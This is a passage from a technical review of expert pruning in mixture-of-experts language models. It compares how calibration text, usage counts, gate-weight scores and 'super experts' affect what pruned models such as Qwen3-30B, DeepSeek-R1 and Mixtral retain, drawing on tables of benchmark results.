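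Pruning can also hurt performance outside the calibration domain when experts are scored by a better measure than usage. When REAP is calibrated on coding and tool-use examples and removes half of Kimi K2's experts, the model keeps almost all of its coding ability, but its multiple-choice average drops from 78.0% to 64.3%. Qwen3-Coder-480B's average drops from 75.0% to 69.2%. With only a quarter of the experts removed, both models stay within a point of their original averages. Lasby and colleagues did not calibrate these two models on web text, so it is unknown how much of the loss different calibration text would have prevented.

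Mixing domains in the calibration set works as a remedy if the pruned model keeps enough experts. Lasby and colleagues calibrated Qwen3-30B on a combination of code, creative writing and mathematics, with three times as many samples as for a single domain. The pruned model did reasonably well with a quarter of its experts removed. With half removed, models calibrated on a single domain did significantly better in that domain than the one calibrated on the mix. One would expect this if each domain relies on partly different experts, because a smaller model cannot keep them all.

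### Removing the experts of a single domain

A more direct test is to delete the experts that only one domain uses heavily. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, did this with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 256 routed experts per layer. They ranked each layer's experts by gate sum, separately for mathematics, science and programming problems. The top 16 experts for the three subjects hardly overlapped, while the top 128 overlapped more. They then deleted the experts that ranked in the top 128 for one subject but for neither of the others.

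| Experts removed | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Specific to mathematics | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Specific to science | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Specific to code | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Dong and colleagues deleted experts that were in the more-used half of their layer in one subject and the less-used half in the other two. Each deletion lowered the score by 8 to 12 points in the first subject and by at most about two points in the others. These results call for some caution because the paper does not report how many experts each deletion removed or how scores change when the same number of other experts is removed. The loss on AIME also amounts to only about three of 30 problems.

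Removing half of all the experts separates the domains less clearly. Dong and colleagues calibrated DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics alone, ranked the experts with their own score, and kept the top 128 in each layer. The model still solved 79.2% of AIME 2024, but its science score fell to 46.9% and its coding score to 46.1%. On a test of operating a computer through typed commands, it scored 3.5%, down from 40.5% before pruning. The mathematics score was 64.6% after calibration on science but 38.0% after calibration on code, so some subjects seem to share more experts than others.

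In Mixtral, the evidence for rarely used experts on which a domain depends comes from a score, not from removing them. *MoE Pathfinder* (Yang, Tian and Song, 2025) treats the model as a network of paths that pass through one expert per layer, gives each path a weight, and counts how often each expert lies on one of the 100 heaviest paths. The first expert in layer 23 was often on these paths for medical exam questions but almost never for GSM8K. Layers 18, 25 and 26 showed similar contrasts, while the first three layers favoured the same experts for every subject.

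The word "path" suggests that the score captures cooperation between layers, but the formula does not. The link from expert i to expert j in the next layer has the weight $a_i r_j$, where $a_i$ is the average length of expert i's output and $r_j$ is the router's average probability for expert j. Each expert also has a factor $e_i$, which is larger if the expert alone comes close to reproducing the whole layer's output. Multiplying everything along a path and collecting the factors that belong to the same expert gives

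$$w_p = \prod_{l} a_{i_l} \, r_{i_l} \, e_{i_l}$$

where $i_l$ is the expert that the path uses in layer l. The corrections that Yang and colleagues apply to the first and last layers supply the factors that would otherwise be missing there. The heaviest path therefore consists of the expert with the highest product in each layer, chosen separately. Since r is much like a usage count, the layer-23 expert may simply receive more medical than arithmetic traffic, which would make it another case of an expert that is common in one domain. But Yang and colleagues do not report the three factors separately, and they did not delete this expert to see whether medical accuracy fell.

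### Protecting specialists without knowing the domain

An engineer who does not know what the pruned model will be used for could try to keep specialists of every kind. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mosaic Pruning*, first keep a few experts that together reproduce each layer's output well. They then sort the tokens of a mixed calibration set into groups with similar hidden states, and cluster the remaining experts by which groups of tokens they handle best. From each cluster, they keep the expert with the highest variability score. If $q_i(t)$ is the share of expert i's total router probability that falls on token t, and there are T tokens, the score is

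$$S_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} q_i(t) \log_2 \big( T \, q_i(t) \big)$$

An expert with the same probability on every token scores zero. One whose probability is spread evenly over just 1% of the tokens scores log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The score doesn't depend on an expert's total traffic, so using it can keep an expert that a usage count would remove. Concentration raises the score equally whether the favoured tokens all come from one subject or are scattered thinly through several, so success with this score could not distinguish the two kinds of rare expert.

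With six of Mixtral's eight experts kept, the method solved 51.3% of GSM8K, compared with 28.7% for Lu and colleagues' search on C4. With four kept, the figures were 28.4% and 22.4%. The results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, show a larger gap but seem unreliable. The four-expert models scored 71.3% and 1.2%. Hu and colleagues report more than 82% for both of their six-expert models, but Lasby and colleagues measured only 52.4% for the intact model. The same two six-expert models also solved at most 16% of MBPP, another set of short programs.

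The comparison also changes both the selection method and the calibration text, because Mosaic Pruning used the mixed set and the search used web text. Hu and colleagues reran the search on the mixed set, but they report the result only for general multiple-choice tests. On those tests, the mixed set made almost no difference to Mixtral (72.8% against 72.7%) and lowered the average of Qwen1.5-MoE from 55.1% to 49.5%. The improvement in mathematics and code could therefore come from the selection method or just from calibration text that included those subjects. The results also do not directly test usage as a measure of importance, because the baseline search minimized output error.

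### How closely the text must match

Even text from the right subject can be the wrong text. Dong and colleagues pruned half of DeepSeek-R1's experts after calibrating on five kinds of material. Their score, called EASY-EP, multiplies gate weight by output length for each use, as REAP does, and adds up the results instead of averaging them. It also gives each token a weight:

$$I_i = \sum_{t \in X_i} g_i(t)\,\lVert E_i(u_t)\rVert \, s_t \qquad\qquad s_t = 1 - \cos(u_t, h_t)$$

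Here $h_t$ is the hidden state after the layer adds the routed experts' outputs to $u_t$. Tokens whose hidden state barely changes direction therefore receive little weight.

| Calibration text | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with the model's own responses | 79.2 | 61.1 | 70.1 |
| Questions with correct answers | 75.3 | 53.9 | 68.0 |
| Questions alone | 66.0 | 50.9 | 70.8 |
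| Pre-training text from the same subject | 29.3 | 38.3 | 66.2 |
| General web text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.9 |

When general web text is used to choose which experts to prune, the model loses all ability in mathematics and code, and its science score falls close to the 25% expected from guessing. Using pre-training-style mathematical documents instead still gives an AIME score about 50 points lower than using the model's own solutions. For a reasoning model, the relevant domain seems to be the text it will write, which differs in style as well as subject. It is therefore risky to conclude that an expert is rarely used in mathematics because it was rarely used on mathematical web pages.

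A small sample of text from a domain is enough to identify the experts it relies on. The 128 experts with the highest gate weights on five programming problems included over 90% of those found with larger samples, and 25 problems were enough to find 99%. Sets chosen using different mathematics competitions shared more than 84% of their experts, compared with about 50% expected for two random halves of a layer.

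Two findings suggest that the calibration text matters less than this. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) pruned gpt-oss-20b by output error, following Lu and colleagues. On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, the pruned model scored 40.8% after calibration on MATH and 38.9% after calibration on C4. On MMLU, it scored 58.5% with MATH and 61.7% with C4. Calibration on a private collection of Traditional Chinese text covering 26 subjects came close to the best result on both tests, with 40.5% and 61.1%. The second finding is that, for seven languages, calibration in English worked about as well as calibration in the test language, as long as most of the experts remained.

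These results are hard to compare with the collapses in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-R1. The intact gpt-oss-20b scored 36.5% on MathQA and 56.3% on MMLU, below all three pruned versions. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found that the same model solves 88.9% of GSM8K, so MathQA is probably a poor measure of its mathematical ability. Salim and colleagues also report no comparison of calibration texts on a task that requires the model to write out a solution, which is where the other models failed. Still, calibrating on the wrong text may do less harm in gpt-oss-20b, whose router probabilities are unusually even within every subject.

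The other contrary finding comes from Jaiswal and colleagues, who write that expert usage in their experiments did not depend strongly on the choice of calibration set. They give no figures, but the remark is plausible for Mixtral, the model they used. Lasby and colleagues got similar results from pruning Mixtral by usage whether they counted usage on web text or on code, and Dong and colleagues cite earlier work in which Mixtral's routing followed syntax more than subject. The remark is clearly wrong as a general rule for models with many small experts. Qwen3-30B, one such model, was also trained with a form of load balancing that allows some experts to be used very heavily in one subject.

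The remark does not contradict Lu and colleagues' experiment, though both concern Mixtral. Their search depends on the experts' outputs as well as their usage, so it can keep different experts even when the usage counts stay similar. Small changes in usage can also reverse a ranking when the counts are nearly even. If one expert handles 26% of web tokens and another 24%, and the two swap figures on mathematics, their order reverses even though usage has hardly changed.

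### Where usage within the domain is enough

If most rarely used experts are used heavily in some other domain, then usage counted in the target domain should be a good basis for pruning. Translation is the most favourable case. Koishekenov, Berard and Nikoulina (2022), in *Memory-efficient NLLB-200*, pruned a model that translates between some 200 languages for use with particular ones. Lu and colleagues describe the scores used for this pruning as statistics of the router's gates, collected while the model was translating. Lasby and colleagues report that the pruning remained effective with up to 80% of the experts removed and no further training. If many experts were rarely used within a language but still essential to it, such heavy pruning based on router statistics should have failed. However, translation into a known language is a narrow task, and these statistics may include gate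 weights as well as counts.

General language models can do well too, as Qwen3-30B did on code. DeepSeek-V3-0324 has as many experts per layer as DeepSeek-R1 but doesn't reason at length before it answers. When Dong and colleagues removed half its experts by usage within each tested domain, its average score over eight tests fell only from 54.1% to 51.4%.

### Experts that are rare even within the domain

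The same procedure failed in DeepSeek-R1. For each domain, Dong and colleagues took 25 problems together with the model's own responses, so the calibration text matched the tests about as closely as it could. These are the averages over the eight tests:

| Model | Experts kept | Random | Usage | Gate sum | EASY-EP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 256 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 128 | 17.4 | 31.6 | 56.5 | 66.6 |
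| DeepSeek-R1 | 64 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 8.8 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 256 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 128 | 21.8 | 51.4 | 53.8 | 54.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 64 | 3.5 | 31.7 | 37.7 | 49.2 |

Pruning DeepSeek-R1 to 128 experts by usage or with EASY-EP produces models of the same size. They differ only in that EASY-EP replaces some experts with others that the router chose less often on the same text. This raised the average score by 35 points, so some of the less-used experts must matter more to these domains than the ones they replaced. Counting how often experts are used would not have revealed this, even with better-chosen text.

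(Several entries in the detailed results are the same to two decimals for both models, including the score of 36.08% on LiveCodeBench after pruning half the experts by usage, so some are probably copying errors. Without LiveCodeBench, the DeepSeek-R1 averages are 31.0% for usage and 67.3% for EASY-EP, so the gap does not depend on that entry.)

This is weaker than the claim that a domain depends on an expert it hardly uses. EASY-EP adds up its scores over tokens, so an expert needs either a fair number of uses or very large effects to rank in the top half. Gate sum, which only weights each selection by its gate weight, already recovers 25 of the 35 points of improvement. Many of the rescued experts may have had middling usage and high gate weights, while many of the busier ones may often have been the last expert chosen, with low weights.

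Pruning to 64 experts gives a better idea of how much individual uses can differ. In a separate set of runs at this size, Dong and colleagues removed parts of their score. With the gate weight alone, DeepSeek-R1 solved 2.7% of AIME 2024. Multiplying the gate weight by output length raised this to 65.3%, multiplying it by the token weight $s_t$ instead raised it to 70.0%, and the full score gave 72.8%. The token weight contains no information about any individual expert. It only makes tokens count more when the layer changes them substantially. If that is enough to improve the result this much, the tokens that matter most must use a very different mix of experts from the rest, even within mathematics. An expert that mostly serves those tokens could have low usage and a large $c_i^D$, like expert Y in the example.

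A single super expert could produce the same pattern. Its extreme outputs would change the hidden state sharply, so either factor would raise its score, while a ranking by gate weight alone might prune it. Keeping one or two such experts would explain the sudden jump from 2.7% to 65% or 70% at least as well as keeping many specialists would. Super experts are essential to every domain, so a jump caused by them would not be evidence that mathematics has rare specialists of its own.

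DeepSeek-R1's long answers may also explain why pruning hurt it so much. After pruning by usage to 128 experts, its score on AIME 2024 fell from 77.1% to 19.3%, while DeepSeek-V3-0324 stayed at 55.7%. Dong and colleagues suspect that pruned reasoning models keep much of their subject knowledge but lose the ability to generate long texts. Modest damage at each token can then add up to a wrong answer, even if no deleted expert contributed very much each time it was used. A small calibration sample is a less likely cause, because 25 problems were enough to identify nearly all of the experts with high gate weights.

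GLM-4.5-Air provides similar evidence at a lower pruning rate. It lost half its coding score when Markovic-Voronov and colleagues deleted the quarter of its experts used least on its own correct solutions, but only about one point with REAP. The deleted experts were used more rarely within the domain than those at stake in DeepSeek-R1. But they were again removed as a large group, and one super expert among them could account for the loss. Finding an expert like Y would require deleting a single expert with low usage in a domain and measuring the effect on that domain alone, which none of these studies did.

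Such an experiment would also have to define the domain, because whether an essential expert is rare depends on how broad the domain is. An expert that handles 0.5% of the tokens in program code might handle 20% of those in database queries, which makes it a common expert for an engineer who prunes a model to write database queries. Any expert is common if the domain is narrow enough, since the domain could include only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. A calibration set of programming exercises may be too narrow for a model that will mainly be used to repair large software projects.

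## A few experts whose removal breaks the whole model

Some experts matter in every domain. If Qwen3-30B skips three of its 6,144 experts, it can no longer solve competition mathematics problems and does worse on every other test. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found these three and a handful like them in other models, and named them super experts. Jaiswal and colleagues had already removed experts from Mixtral one at a time and found that a few matter on every dataset, but their results did not show why.

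### How to find a super expert

The search started from an oddity of hidden states. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) had described how a few entries in the hidden states of ordinary language models are far larger than the rest, in some cases by a factor of 100,000. Su and colleagues wanted to know which part of a mixture-of-experts model produces these massive activations. For every expert e in layer l, they recorded $a_{l,e}$, the largest absolute value that appears anywhere in the expert's output on a sample of text. An expert is a super expert if

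$$a_{l,e} > P_{99.5}, \qquad a_{l,e} > \tfrac{1}{10}\, a_{\max} \qquad \text{and} \qquad l \in L$$

Here $P_{99.5}$ is the value that only 0.5% of experts exceed, $a_{\max}$ is the highest value, and L is the set of layers where massive activations form. Layer numbers in the table start from zero.

| Model | Experts, including shared ones | Super experts | Their layers | Their largest outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
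| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 3 | 1 to 3 | 430 to 744 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15,677 | 10 | 8 to 35 | 67 to 616 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1,782 | 2 | 3 and 4 | 462 and 1,424 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 256 | 1 | 1 | 5,600 |

The rule picks out the same experts in Qwen3-30B on English, Chinese, mathematical, legal and medical text and on program code. It also picks out the same three in four versions of the model, from the base model to one trained for reasoning. The count for DeepSeek-R1 is less certain, because the largest output of its weakest super expert is 67, just above the cutoff of 61.6. Five of its ten super experts are shared experts, so methods that prune only routed experts would never delete them.

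### Removal against random controls

Su and colleagues skipped the super experts whenever the router selected them, without substituting other experts. For comparison, they skipped the same number of randomly chosen experts, from either the whole model or the same layers as the super experts. The averages in the table cover nine tests, including GSM8K and MMLU.

| Model and test | Intact | Without super experts | Without random experts | Without random experts from the same layers |
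|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, average | 70.22 | 55.00 | 70.36 | 70.21 |
| Qwen3-30B, GSM8K | 89.61 | 42.38 | 89.84 | 89.55 |
| Qwen3-30B, WikiText-2 perplexity | 8.70 | 59.86 | 8.71 | 8.70 |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, AIME 2024 | 80.00 | 0.00 | 80.00 | 80.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MATH-500 | 97.60 | 4.00 | 98.00 | 98.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1, WikiText-2 perplexity | 3.33 | 5.18 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, average | 60.27 | 43.90 | 60.30 | 60.18 |
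| Mixtral 8x7B, average | 67.84 | 49.38 | 67.82 | 67.68 |

Removing random experts changes almost nothing, even in the same layers, so the damage does not occur simply because early layers are fragile. Removing the critical experts from DeepSeek-R1 raises its loss by only 0.44 nats per token, but the model then solves almost none of the MATH-500 problems because it repeats itself until it reaches the length limit in nearly every answer. This is another case where perplexity can reveal little about the quality of generated text.

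An expert can produce huge outputs without being essential. Three experts in Qwen3-30B's last layer also produce extreme values, but there are no later layers for those values to affect, and removing the three experts leaves perplexity at 8.71.

In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) confirmed the result for DeepSeek-V2-Lite under more realistic conditions. They removed its two super experts and sent their tokens to the next experts in the router's ranking, as happens after real pruning. Average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests was 57.97%, compared with 66.83% when they removed two other experts from the same layers. Removing only expert 54 in layer 3 lowered accuracy by 5.17 points, although perplexity rose only from 9.45 to 9.76.

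Not every model has such experts. Ali and colleagues found none in OLMoE or in Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model. The closest candidate in OLMoE was dispensable. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, set single weights to zero instead of removing whole experts. Every mixture-of-experts model in the test had suspiciously large activations, but only Qwen3 stopped writing coherent text. The weights responsible were in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had found. Wesel suspects that Qwen3's whole-batch load balancing lets experts specialise more, which makes them harder to replace, but testing this would require expensive training runs. Training can also work against super experts. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the developers of LongCat-Flash used extra loss terms to suppress massive activations from the start.

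### From the first token to the rest of the text

The damage begins at the first token. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that the attention step therefore applies the same fixed transformation to the first token in every text and pushes its hidden state in the same direction. In Llama 2 7B, a model without experts, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary produce massive activations when they come first.

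In Qwen3-30B, the router gives the first token exceptionally high scores for the super experts, while its scores for other tokens are spread more evenly. Layers 1, 2 and 3 have one super expert each (numbers 68, 92 and 82), and each adds a huge value to the first token's hidden state. Su and colleagues traced each of these values to a single weight, and all three weights write to the same entry of the hidden state, number 940 of 2,048. Because every layer adds its output to the state it received, the huge value persists through nearly all the later layers.

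Before each attention step, the model rescales the hidden state x, which has d entries:

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}}$$

Suppose one of the 2,048 entries is 1,000 and the others are about 1. The formula shrinks the others to about 0.045, which removes most of what distinguished this token from other tokens. The attention step therefore receives nearly the same vector for the first token in every text.

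An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it can attend to. It turns the results into weights that sum to one and outputs the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key and value vectors are unusually short, but that its key vector points in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries. The first token therefore attracts a large share of attention while adding very little to the result. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Since the weights have to sum to one, a head with nothing useful to add can put most of its weight on the sink and leave the hidden state almost unchanged.

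Removing the super experts from Qwen3-30B cuts its attention to the first token by about 90%, and by even more in some layers. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, found that nearly all of the lost attention moves to the rest of the text. Attention heads that would have added almost nothing then mix in content from other tokens at every position.

Two experiments test parts of this chain separately. Aleksandrov and colleagues removed only the oversized entry from expert 68's output, and only at the first three positions. From layer 3 on, the sink lost two thirds of its attention, while a random change of the same length had much less effect. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Where Prefill Expert Reduction Hurts MoE Models*, left the experts unchanged and prevented the end of the prompt and the answer from attending to the first token. This raised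 the loss on Qwen3-30B's own short answers by 40.6 nats, compared with 0.01 for hiding a random token. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the increase was only 1.07 nats. The sink explains the collapse well in Qwen3-30B, but it may explain only part of the damage in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

It is less clear why the text becomes repetitive. Su and colleagues suggest that the model can no longer detect where to stop. Their evidence comes from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model without experts, in which features linked to the equivalent weights respond strongly to the marker that ends a text. In Qwen3, however, Wesel found that zeroing the three weights made the end marker more likely, and at ordinary settings the model often ended its reply at once. The replies became repetitive only when Wesel made the choice of tokens much more random. Disrupted attention could cause both kinds of failure, so neither observation shows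 that super experts have a special role in ending a text.

### What a usage count registers

A super expert is essential at only one position per text. In a text of 2,048 tokens, that position adds one to its usage count, while an average expert in Qwen3-30B has a count of 128. Removing the three super experts raises the loss by 1.93 nats per token, or almost 4,000 nats over a text of that length. Nearly all of this increase occurs at positions after the first. The total rise in loss includes those positions, but even the single-token measure of Engmann and colleagues would miss them if it covered only the prediction right after the first token.

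This does not mean super experts are rarely used, because the router can also select them for ordinary tokens. Aleksandrov and colleagues measured their usage while models classified online comments. In Qwen3-30B, the three super experts received between 0.1 and 1.3 times the even share, or roughly 0.6% to 8% of tokens. The inputs averaged 153 tokens, so an expert that processed only one token in each would have about 0.1 times the even share. The least-used super expert may therefore process little more than one token per input. In gpt-oss-20b, the two experts that meet the output criterion each received about three times the even share, or more than a third of all tokens.

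Pruning by usage can delete super experts, and sparing them can prevent the resulting damage. Aleksandrov and colleagues adapted Qwen3-30B to the comment task by adding learned vectors to its input or its attention layers, without changing the model's own weights. They then deleted the half of the experts in each layer that each adapted version used least. Two of the versions stopped giving readable answers. For those two, the researchers repeated the deletion but removed other experts in place of the three super experts. The scores below are F1, which measures how well the chosen labels match the correct ones.

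| Adapted version | Intact | Least-used half deleted | Same number deleted, super experts spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 learned input vectors | 0.816 | 0.330 | 0.803 |
| 500 learned attention vectors | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0.768 |

A model that answers nothing also scores 0.330. Sparing the super experts hardly changed how much traffic the deletion removed, so the model collapsed because of which experts were missing. However, the unadapted model still gave readable answers after pruning by usage deleted two of the three super experts.

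Ali and colleagues found an even clearer case in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They deleted 832 routed experts, half of the total, and let the router choose among the rest without rescaling the original gate weights. Pruning by usage left accuracy about six points lower than pruning by the output-variance score of Zhang and colleagues. Keeping expert 54 in layer 3 closed 91% of that gap on one calibration sample and 83% on another, so most of the gap came from removing that one expert.

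The loss of super experts cannot explain the damage in every model. OLMoE has no super experts, but pruning half its experts by usage left it scoring 7.6 points lower than pruning by output variance did. No one has checked whether deleting super experts caused the collapses of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5-Air.

### Would an averaged score miss them?

REAP divides by the number of tokens an expert processes, which could dilute a single huge contribution. Suppose that in each text an expert processes n tokens, that gate weight times output length is B for the first token, and that it averages m for the others. Its REAP score is then

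$$\frac{B}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,m$$

As an invented example, suppose B = 300, m = 0.5 and a typical expert scores 0.5. With average usage in a text of 2,048 tokens, n is 128 and the super expert scores 2.8, well above its neighbours. If the router uses it only a tenth as often, n is about 13 and the score rises to 23.5. Averaging therefore favours a super expert that processes few other tokens. A more heavily used one is at greater risk in long calibration texts. With 16,384 tokens and average usage, n is 1,024 and the score is only 0.8. Lasby and colleagues used samples of up to that length for their largest models.

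Of the scores tested on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, only usage deleted expert 54; REAP kept it. A gate sum has a similar weakness to usage, because even a gate weight of one adds only one to the total for each text. Any score that includes output length has a good chance of keeping a super expert, whether it sums or averages. Such a score may also keep the experts in the last layer whose huge outputs hardly matter.

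### Support for attention or stored knowledge?

One objection is that super experts only keep attention working, so the model's failure without them doesn't show that they store its knowledge. Without its super experts, Qwen3-30B still scores 56.0% on MMLU, down from 77.8%, and 76.1% on an easier set of science questions, down from 79.5%. Much of what it knows must therefore be stored elsewhere. DeepSeek-R1 without its super experts scores only 5% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give about 25%, so its main problem is probably that it fails to deliver an answer.

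Other parts of a model can also do what these experts do. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes models in which a learned parameter replaces the first token as the attention sink. Every attention head in gpt-oss-20b has such a parameter. When Aleksandrov and colleagues removed the model's two experts with extreme outputs, its F1 on the comment task rose from 0.631 to 0.660, and most adapted versions also changed little. In one version of Qwen3-30B, the learned attention vectors made the super experts unnecessary, and removing all three lowered F1 only from 0.807 to 0.803. But that version did very badly on ordinary text, with a perplexity of 275 compared with about 7 for the original model.

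The sink may do more than absorb spare attention. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites research that treats it as a way for heads to do nothing, and newer work that argues it carries information about the whole input. If the newer work is right, removing super experts also destroys some content, though that content is about the current text rather than facts learned in training.

A super expert's causal contribution measures the damage from removing it, whatever the reason for that damage, so the objection does not reduce it. Deleting the three experts from Qwen3-30B breaks the model, and usage counts do not predict this. The objection does mean that super experts cannot be used as evidence that little-used experts store rare knowledge.

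If removing an expert worsened a model's answers to one kind of question much more than to others, that selective loss would be evidence that the expert stored knowledge. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) looked for such a loss with concepts such as religion and clock times, using 64 prompts per concept. It compared the effect of removing one expert that the router had selected for the concept with the effect of removing a matched expert. It found no reliable selective loss, perhaps because other experts compensated.

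Ali and colleagues found a more selective effect in OLMoE when they compared two ways of deleting half the model's experts. The two sets of 512 deleted experts differed in only about 30. One choice lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.6 to 4.3 points, to the level of guessing, while the average over nine tests stayed similar. The experts responsible had outputs of ordinary size, so a score that finds super experts by their extreme outputs would not have protected them from deletion.

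## Frequently used experts that can be removed

Aleksandrov and colleagues adapted gpt-oss-20b in several ways to label online comments. In every adapted version, the router sent expert 5 in layer 17 between 3.5 and 7.3 times the even share of tokens, or roughly 44% to 91% of them, so pruning by usage would always keep this expert. But when the researchers removed it together with the model's other expert with extreme outputs, most versions changed little, and the unadapted model improved slightly.

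A single case doesn't show how often heavily used experts are unimportant. Engmann and colleagues looked for a general relation between use and importance by removing thousands of experts at individual tokens.

### Two removals at the same token

The experiments used OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE, which has 60 routed experts per layer and selects four. Each routed expert received four scores, measured on Wikipedia articles: its usage, its activation norm, its average gate weight when selected, and the standard deviation of its activations.

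The researchers then picked a token and looked only at the experts the router had selected for it. They zeroed the one with the highest score, recorded the rise in loss for the next token, restored it, and did the same with the lowest-scoring one. If a score identifies the experts that matter, the difference D between the two rises should be positive on average. They repeated this at 200 token positions for each of the four scores, in five layers of each model, which gives 60 combinations. For each, they report Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation:

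$$d = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D}$$

With 20 combinations per model, one would be expected to fall below the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by chance. Engmann and colleagues therefore required p < 0.0025 and a consistent result from a rank-based test. No combination met both requirements. The table groups their results by score, with averages and counts calculated from their figures.

| Score | Lowest and highest d | Average d | Positive results out of 15 |
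|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | −0.13 to 0.16 | 0.03 | 10 |
| Activation norm | −0.10 to 0.16 | 0.06 | 14 |
| Average gate weight | −0.10 to 0.13 | 0.01 | 8 |
| Activation spread | −0.10 to 0.22 | 0.06 | 12 |

To check that the test could detect an effect, they repeated it with the gate weight the router gave each expert for that token. In OLMoE, d rose from −0.11 in the first layer to 0.231 in the last (p = 0.0013), the only result they count as significant. In the other two models, d never exceeded 0.124.

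This check is less reassuring than it looks, because the result for the gate weight in OLMoE's last layer should fail by the rule that excluded a similar result in Qwen1.5-MoE. Activation spread in the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE had almost the same effect size (0.222, p = 0.002), but Engmann and colleagues dismissed it because the rank-based test gave p = 0.036. For the OLMoE gate weight, the rank-based test gave p = 0.019, which also misses the corrected threshold of 0.01 for that experiment.

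Engmann and colleagues also describe the signs as inconsistent, as they would be if there were no effect. That description fits usage and average gate weight, but the sign for activation norm was positive in 14 of 15 cases. If the cases were independent and there were no effect, this would happen about once in 2,000 tries. The cases may not be fully independent, since the same tokens could appear in several, but experts with larger outputs probably matter slightly more per use.

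A small d can also hide a large difference between experts. Suppose zeroing the high-scoring expert does 1 nat of damage at 2% of positions and none elsewhere, while zeroing the low-scoring one never does any. All the damage then comes from removing the high-scoring expert, but d is only 0.14. In a sample of 200 positions, only about four would show any difference, too few for the rank-based test to reach significance. The damage from real removals is also concentrated at a few positions, at least in OLMoE's last layer.

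### Why the audit does not refute pruning by usage

Engmann and colleagues conclude that when pruning by such scores works, it isn't because the scores identify dispensable experts. Their audit doesn't support this conclusion for usage, because it compares experts processing the same token and so measures only their contributions per use. An expert's total contribution also depends on how often it runs, which doesn't affect the audit's result.

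Suppose an expert's contribution per use is unrelated to how often it is used. If one expert handles 20% of tokens and another handles 5%, and each contributes 0.01 nats per use, removing the first raises the average loss by 0.002 nats and removing the second raises it by 0.0005. Under this assumption, total contribution grows in proportion to usage on average, so deleting the least-used experts is a sensible rule. The paper does not consider this argument. Its null result would be evidence against pruning by usage only if contribution per use fell steeply enough as usage rose to cancel the difference in usage, but the average d for usage is slightly positive.

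The audit gives more reason to doubt scores that leave usage out. MAN, for example, ranks experts by average output length, which is useful only if that length reflects how much an expert contributes each time it is used. The audit found at most a weak relation between the two. It did not test REAP.

A rule that works on average can still fail badly for particular experts, as it does for super experts, and it helps little when usage is nearly even. The audit also measured loss only at the token where it removed the expert, so it missed any harm to later tokens, and that harm might depend on usage.

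Engmann and colleagues say their results do not show that pruning by these scores fails in practice. With 200 positions, the 95% confidence interval around each effect size d extends about 0.14 either way, so they claim only that no score had a reliably positive effect, not that the effects are zero. They removed one expert at one position, whereas pruning removes many experts at every position. All three models they tested have many small experts, and they leave open whether the scores work better in Mixtral or in models like Switch. They used only Wikipedia text.

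One of their additional analyses suggests that averages over many tokens do carry information. In Qwen1.5-MoE, removing experts with higher average gate weights tended to change the hidden state more (rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.74). From layer 6 onwards, experts whose removal changed the hidden state more also tended to rank higher on a measure of their effect on the model's output scores (0.28 to 0.39). Pruning requires predicting an expert's average effect, which is easier than predicting its effect on a single token.

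### Removing seven of eight experts

In a separate experiment on OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues removed several of the eight active experts at once, starting from the highest gate weight. They tested six layers, one at a time, at 500 token positions each. The table shows the average rise in loss in nats.

| Layer | 1 removed | 2 removed | 4 removed | 7 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
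| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 (last) | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

In layers 0 to 9, removing seven of a token's eight experts increases the loss by an average of at most 0.083 nats, which would raise a perplexity of 10 to about 10.9. In the last layer, the same removal increases the loss by 0.431 nats, which would raise it to 15.4.

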